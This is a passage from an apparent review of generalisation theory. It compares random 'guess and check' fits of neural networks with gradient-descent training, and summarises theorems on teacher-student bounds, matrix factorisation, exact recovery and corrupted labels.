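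This shrinkage partly reflects the fall in all the error rates. With 30 MNIST images, the random fits made 1.7 times as many errors as the trained networks, and with 600 they made 2.2 times as many. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. The results therefore do not show that random fits would match trained networks on larger datasets. The trained networks were also fitted using Adam with a method for two-valued weights, so the comparison does not isolate the Euclidean margin bias of gradient descent.

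### Why a random fit can generalise

Random fits do much better than chance, and a theorem in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) explains how this is possible. The theorem assumes that a small "teacher" network produced all the labels without error, and that a larger "student" network learns from them by guess and check.

1. Let p be the probability that a random student computes exactly the same function as the teacher. Such a student always fits the data, so guess and check needs at most about 1/p draws on average.
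2. The draws do not depend on the training data. The method therefore selects from a list of about 1/p candidates that was fixed in advance.
3. A candidate with test error ε fits n independent examples with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). Once n is well above ln(1/p)/ε, it is unlikely that any bad candidate on the list fits.

It remains to estimate how small p is. Suppose there are 100 inputs, the teacher has 5 hidden neurons, the student has 1,000, and each weight can take one of four values, including zero. The student has 101,000 weights. It copies the teacher if 5 of its neurons have the teacher's weights and the other 995 have output weights of zero. This fixes only 1,500 weights, because a neuron's input weights do not matter when its output weight is zero. So ln(1/p) is at most 1,500 · ln 4, or about 2,080.

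For a test error below 10% with 95% confidence, the theorem then requires about 21,000 examples. A classical count of all the student's possible weight settings would require about 1.4 million. With 5,000 hidden neurons in the student, the theorem requires about 76,000 examples, so extra width increases the number of examples needed, but by much less than one would expect from the number of weights. The increase is larger in deeper networks, unless each neuron has its own scaling factor that can switch it off.

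In this account, the fitting method treats all weight settings alike, but the architecture favours simple functions because many different weight settings compute them.

The theorem assumes a small teacher network that is always right, and nobody knows whether one exists for real images. Buzaglo and colleagues calculated that the teacher could have only about 241,000 parameters, with layers one eighth as wide as the ResNet's, if the bound is to match the 30% test error of an 18-layer ResNet on ImageNet.

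### A model in which random fits fail

Width can also make randomly chosen fits generalise poorly. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues proved this for matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a network, in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025). The model learns a product of weight matrices, and the task is to recover an unknown matrix from a limited number of measurements. The unknown matrix has low rank, so its rows are all combinations of a few patterns. For example, if a 2 × 2 matrix has rank one, its first row is (1, 2) and its second row starts with 2, the missing entry must be 4.

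When the weight matrices are very wide and random, the entries of their product are almost independent, so matching the three known entries gives almost no information about the fourth. Alexander and colleagues prove that as the width grows, random weights that fit the known entries become no better than random weights chosen without looking at the data. An earlier theorem shows that, for products of two matrices, gradient descent from small starting weights recovers the matrix at any width. Their paper gave the first proof that guess and check can do worse than gradient descent.

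Increasing depth, unlike increasing width, makes random fits better. A product of many random matrices is close to rank one, because its largest singular value grows faster than the rest. If the unknown matrix also has rank one, the probability that a random fit is poor falls in inverse proportion to the depth. In experiments with 5 × 5 matrices and 15 measurements, random fits got worse with width and better with depth.

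The width result is consistent with the bound of Buzaglo and colleagues, which also requires more data as the student gets wider and so guarantees nothing for a very wide network with a fixed number of measurements. The depth result is the opposite of what Peleg and Hein saw on images. It depends on a rank-one target, which suits deep products especially well, and on rescaling the product to a fixed size. The study also measures errors in numerical values, so it does not show that margin maximization is the reason gradient descent avoids overfitting in classification.

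### Exact recovery and wrong labels

Other theorems make different assumptions about weights and labels. In December 2025, Yoshida, Ishikawa and Imaizumi proved in *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* that models chosen at random from those that fit the training data exactly can reach a test error of exactly zero with a finite number of examples. They assume noiseless numerical targets generated by a teacher model, and smooth activations such as the hyperbolic tangent.

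Each training example adds an equation that the weights must satisfy, which lowers the dimension of the set of wrong fits by one. The set of weights that compute the teacher's function never shrinks. Once the wrong fits have a lower dimension than the correct ones, a random fit is correct with probability one. For the network in the previous example, with biases added, 1,507 training examples are enough, although the student has 102,001 parameters.

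This argument does not apply to classification. A class label only requires the score to have the right sign, and such an inequality usually leaves the dimension unchanged. Noise in the targets would also invalidate the argument. Yoshida and colleagues tested the prediction on MNIST, but random sampling required too much computation for most of that experiment, so they used Adam instead and checked the results with a gradient-free search.

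In *Deep lifts* (October 2026), Madhow and Wang allow ReLU networks of any depth with continuous weights. An exact copy of the teacher then has probability zero, so they count students whose weights are close to those of a copy. This works only if small changes to the weights barely affect the teacher's output. If the teacher has width w and depth d, and the student has width W and depth D, the test error is at most of order wdWD/n, ignoring logarithms. The student has about W²D weights, so the bound is useful when the teacher is much smaller than the student.

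They also let an adversary change some of the training labels. In the proof, they add a part to the teacher that produces a narrow spike at each corrupted example. This shows that a fairly small network can fit all the labels, although a random fit need not contain such spikes. If a fraction ε of the labels is corrupted and there is enough data and depth, the error is at most of order Wε, but this bound exceeds 100% unless ε is smaller than about 1/W.

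Madhow and Wang do not show that random fits overfit benignly when a fixed share of the labels is wrong. Overfitting was tempered both in the random binary-weight networks of Harel and colleagues and in the trained image networks of Mallinar and colleagues. This suggests that much of the harm comes from fitting the wrong labels, however the fit is found.

### How much each contributes

Supporters of the volume hypothesis can now accept that the algorithm matters too. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) accepts that gradient descent has further biases that help, but argues that volume explains much of the effect. Pakman and colleagues likewise regard architecture and algorithm as complementary. They also attribute volume to a more basic preference for simple functions, since whether a fit is "good" depends on the test data as well as the network.

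The best-controlled comparison, by Peleg and Hein, is consistent with this view. On 16 images, random fits reached 82.8% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing, and gradient descent added another 13.5 percentage points. We cannot assume that these proportions hold for large datasets, because neither guess and check nor the Wang–Landau estimates of Pakman and colleagues come close to the tens of thousands of images on which people usually train such networks. The estimates that reach 600 images require weights with only two possible values.
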